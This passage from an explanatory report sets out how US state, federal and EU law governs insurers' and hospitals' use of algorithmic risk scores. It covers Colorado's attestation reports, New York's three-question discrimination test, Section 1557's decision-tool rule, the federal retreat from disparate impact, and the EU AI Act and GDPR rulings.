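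Each year the insurer must send the Division a report of up to ten pages in which an officer attests that the insurer complies. Life insurers report on 1 December, and car and health insurers on 1 July. An insurer that cannot attest to compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem, and breaches can lead to fines or the loss of its licence.

The regulation also requires insurers to describe their tests for unfair discrimination, but the Division has kept postponing this duty because it has not adopted a test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), reissued that October, excused life insurers from the duty only for their 2024 and 2025 reports, and the Division expected it to apply afterwards. ResourcePro describes a waiver of 10 June 2026 that has no end date, so life insurers did not have to describe their testing in the reports due on 1 December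 2026.

Colorado requires insurers to maintain a system for acting on test results, but the Division has not yet adopted an official test. Insurers should still run their own tests, because the statute's ban on unfair discrimination covers every insurance practice and applies without further rules, and the commissioner may investigate their models. An insurer that has already found and corrected a problem is in a better position during an investigation than one that waited for instructions.

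Colorado's general law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The insurance test comes under a different law and has a different start date.

### New York and the model bulletin

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter gives the department's reading of existing law and tells insurers not to use external data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that the result is not unfairly discriminatory. The insurer has to answer up to three questions:

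1. Does the data or model have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group?
2. If it does, is there a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect?
3. If there is, could a different variable or method meet the insurer's needs with less discrimination?

The third question matters most for credit records. The insurer with 2,000 customers could answer the second question by showing that people with low credit cost more to insure. It would then have to consider the discrimination-free price, which cuts the gap between the groups from $130 to $80 but raises the typical pricing error from $137 to $150. A regulator could reasonably say that an insurer can accept an extra $13 of error. The letter sets no limit on the gap, so much depends on the examiner.

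New York also expects insurers to assess the models and data they buy from other companies. *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, an InsuranceNewsNet article about the earlier proposal, quotes an industry observer who found this the most striking part.

Most other states that have acted rely on less detailed guidance. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on 4 December 2023, and about half of the states have issued versions of it. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI and says they should have a written programme for governing it. It encourages them to test for bias, but sets no test or threshold. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes Colorado's requirements as more prescriptive. In June 2026, the Texas Department of Insurance issued its own reminder, *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26*,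 which covers decisions that AI supports as well as those it makes.

According to JD Supra, Connecticut was the third state to adopt the model bulletin, after Alaska and New Hampshire. Its version also tells insurers what documents examiners may ask for (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). In *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December that the state had proposed going further, by requiring insurers to keep testing such systems and have a way to halt unauthorised actions. For now, Connecticut insurers still work under the 2024 bulletin.

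The NAIC is also piloting a standard tool for regulators to examine insurers' AI. Regulators can choose whether to use it, and insurers have objected to it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the pilot has since expanded to machine learning, which matters here because many health scores are ordinary predictive models, not chatbots.

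The federal government may try to block some of these state rules. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, reported in June that states were passing more AI rules six months after President Trump had warned them not to, while Congress had stalled. State insurance rules are better protected than most because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override a state's insurance law unless the statute is specifically about insurance.

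### Hospitals and health plans that direct care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers hospitals and doctors that accept Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024), and most health insurers. If an insurer's main business is health cover and it receives federal money for any of its plans, HHS applies the ban to everything it does. A short-term policy from such an insurer can therefore be exempt from the four rating factors and still come under Section 1557.

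HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210* forbids discrimination through a "patient care decision support tool", which means any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. A score used to choose whom a nurse should visit probably qualifies, because HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) includes risk prediction and resource allocation among the uses covered. Tools for booking appointments, coding bills or planning staff do not qualify, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

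The general ban took effect on 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025 hospitals and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure one of the six protected traits, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Income, debt and home ownership do not measure any of the six, so a hospital that uses a score built only from such records is subject to the general ban but has no specific duty to look for problems.

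Adding age to the score triggers the duty, but a builder should still add it because it removes the false link between long residence and illness. Leaving it out to avoid some paperwork would make the score worse. The civil rights office writes that age is more likely than race to have a clinical purpose and that its use may not need extensive mitigation.

The hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex, so the duty would apply to it today. It is less certain that the hospital would have found that cost was a poor target. The office suggests asking vendors for a list of inputs, reading published research, letting staff override the tool and auditing its results in use. An audit that compared scores with patients' health would have revealed the problem, but a list of inputs would not.

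Insurers worried that using hardship to choose which members to help might count as discrimination. HHS replied that programmes may use social factors to identify people who need help, as long as they do not discriminate on a protected trait. A plan can therefore send nurses first to members who have moved often.

This rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026), published on 2 June, confirms that the other provisions stand, including the one on decision tools. It is less certain whether HHS will enforce it. The American College of Radiology wrote in 2025 that the department's intentions had become less clear after it reorganised and removed several compliance guides from its website.

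### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising enforcement of rules against disparate impact and to begin repealing some of them. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the main ban on racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Section 1557 itself is unchanged.

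The retreat matters more for health scores than for deliberate discrimination, because scores built from financial and housing records rarely come with evidence of intent. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone, and many courts apply the same limit to racial discrimination claims under Section 1557. Patients therefore depended mainly on federal officials to challenge a score that was neutral on its face. A hospital that keeps using a score after learning that it disadvantages Black patients is in a weaker legal position, since a court might treat that as evidence of intent.

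The 2025 federal order does not automatically change state law. Colorado's statute applies to the result of using the data, and the analysis in New York's letter starts with the effect on protected groups. An insurer that dropped its fairness tests because of the order could still face legal trouble in both states.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. This category does not include car insurance. The Act has an exemption for systems that do only minor tasks, but it does not apply to scores that profile individuals. A table of surcharges written entirely by hand probably falls outside the Act because it is not an AI system.

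A company that develops a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. An insurer must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it for pricing. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias. This would allow a more direct audit than guessing race from names and addresses.

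These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 already bans direct and indirect racial discrimination in the supply of services. In 2015 the European Court of Justice applied it to a Bulgarian electricity company that had put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at ordinary height elsewhere. The court ruled that this could be discrimination even though the company treated everyone in the district alike. An insurer that uses a neighbourhood score has to consider whether the score discriminates in the same way.

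The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of health data, including information about a person's risk of disease. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can itself be sensitive. A score that predicts illness from debts and addresses may therefore count as health data, even though none of its inputs are medical. An insurer would then need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it.

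The Regulation also limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the court applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that sells health scores to insurers could be responsible in the same way, even if the insurers make the final decisions.

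People can also ask to see what data a company holds on them and how it reached an automated decision. The court ruled in 2025 that the company must explain the procedure it actually applied in a way the person can understand, although a court or regulator may weigh this against trade secrets. In the EU, the PropPublica reporter whose LexisNexis file contained no health score could also have asked for the score and an explanation of how their old addresses affected it.
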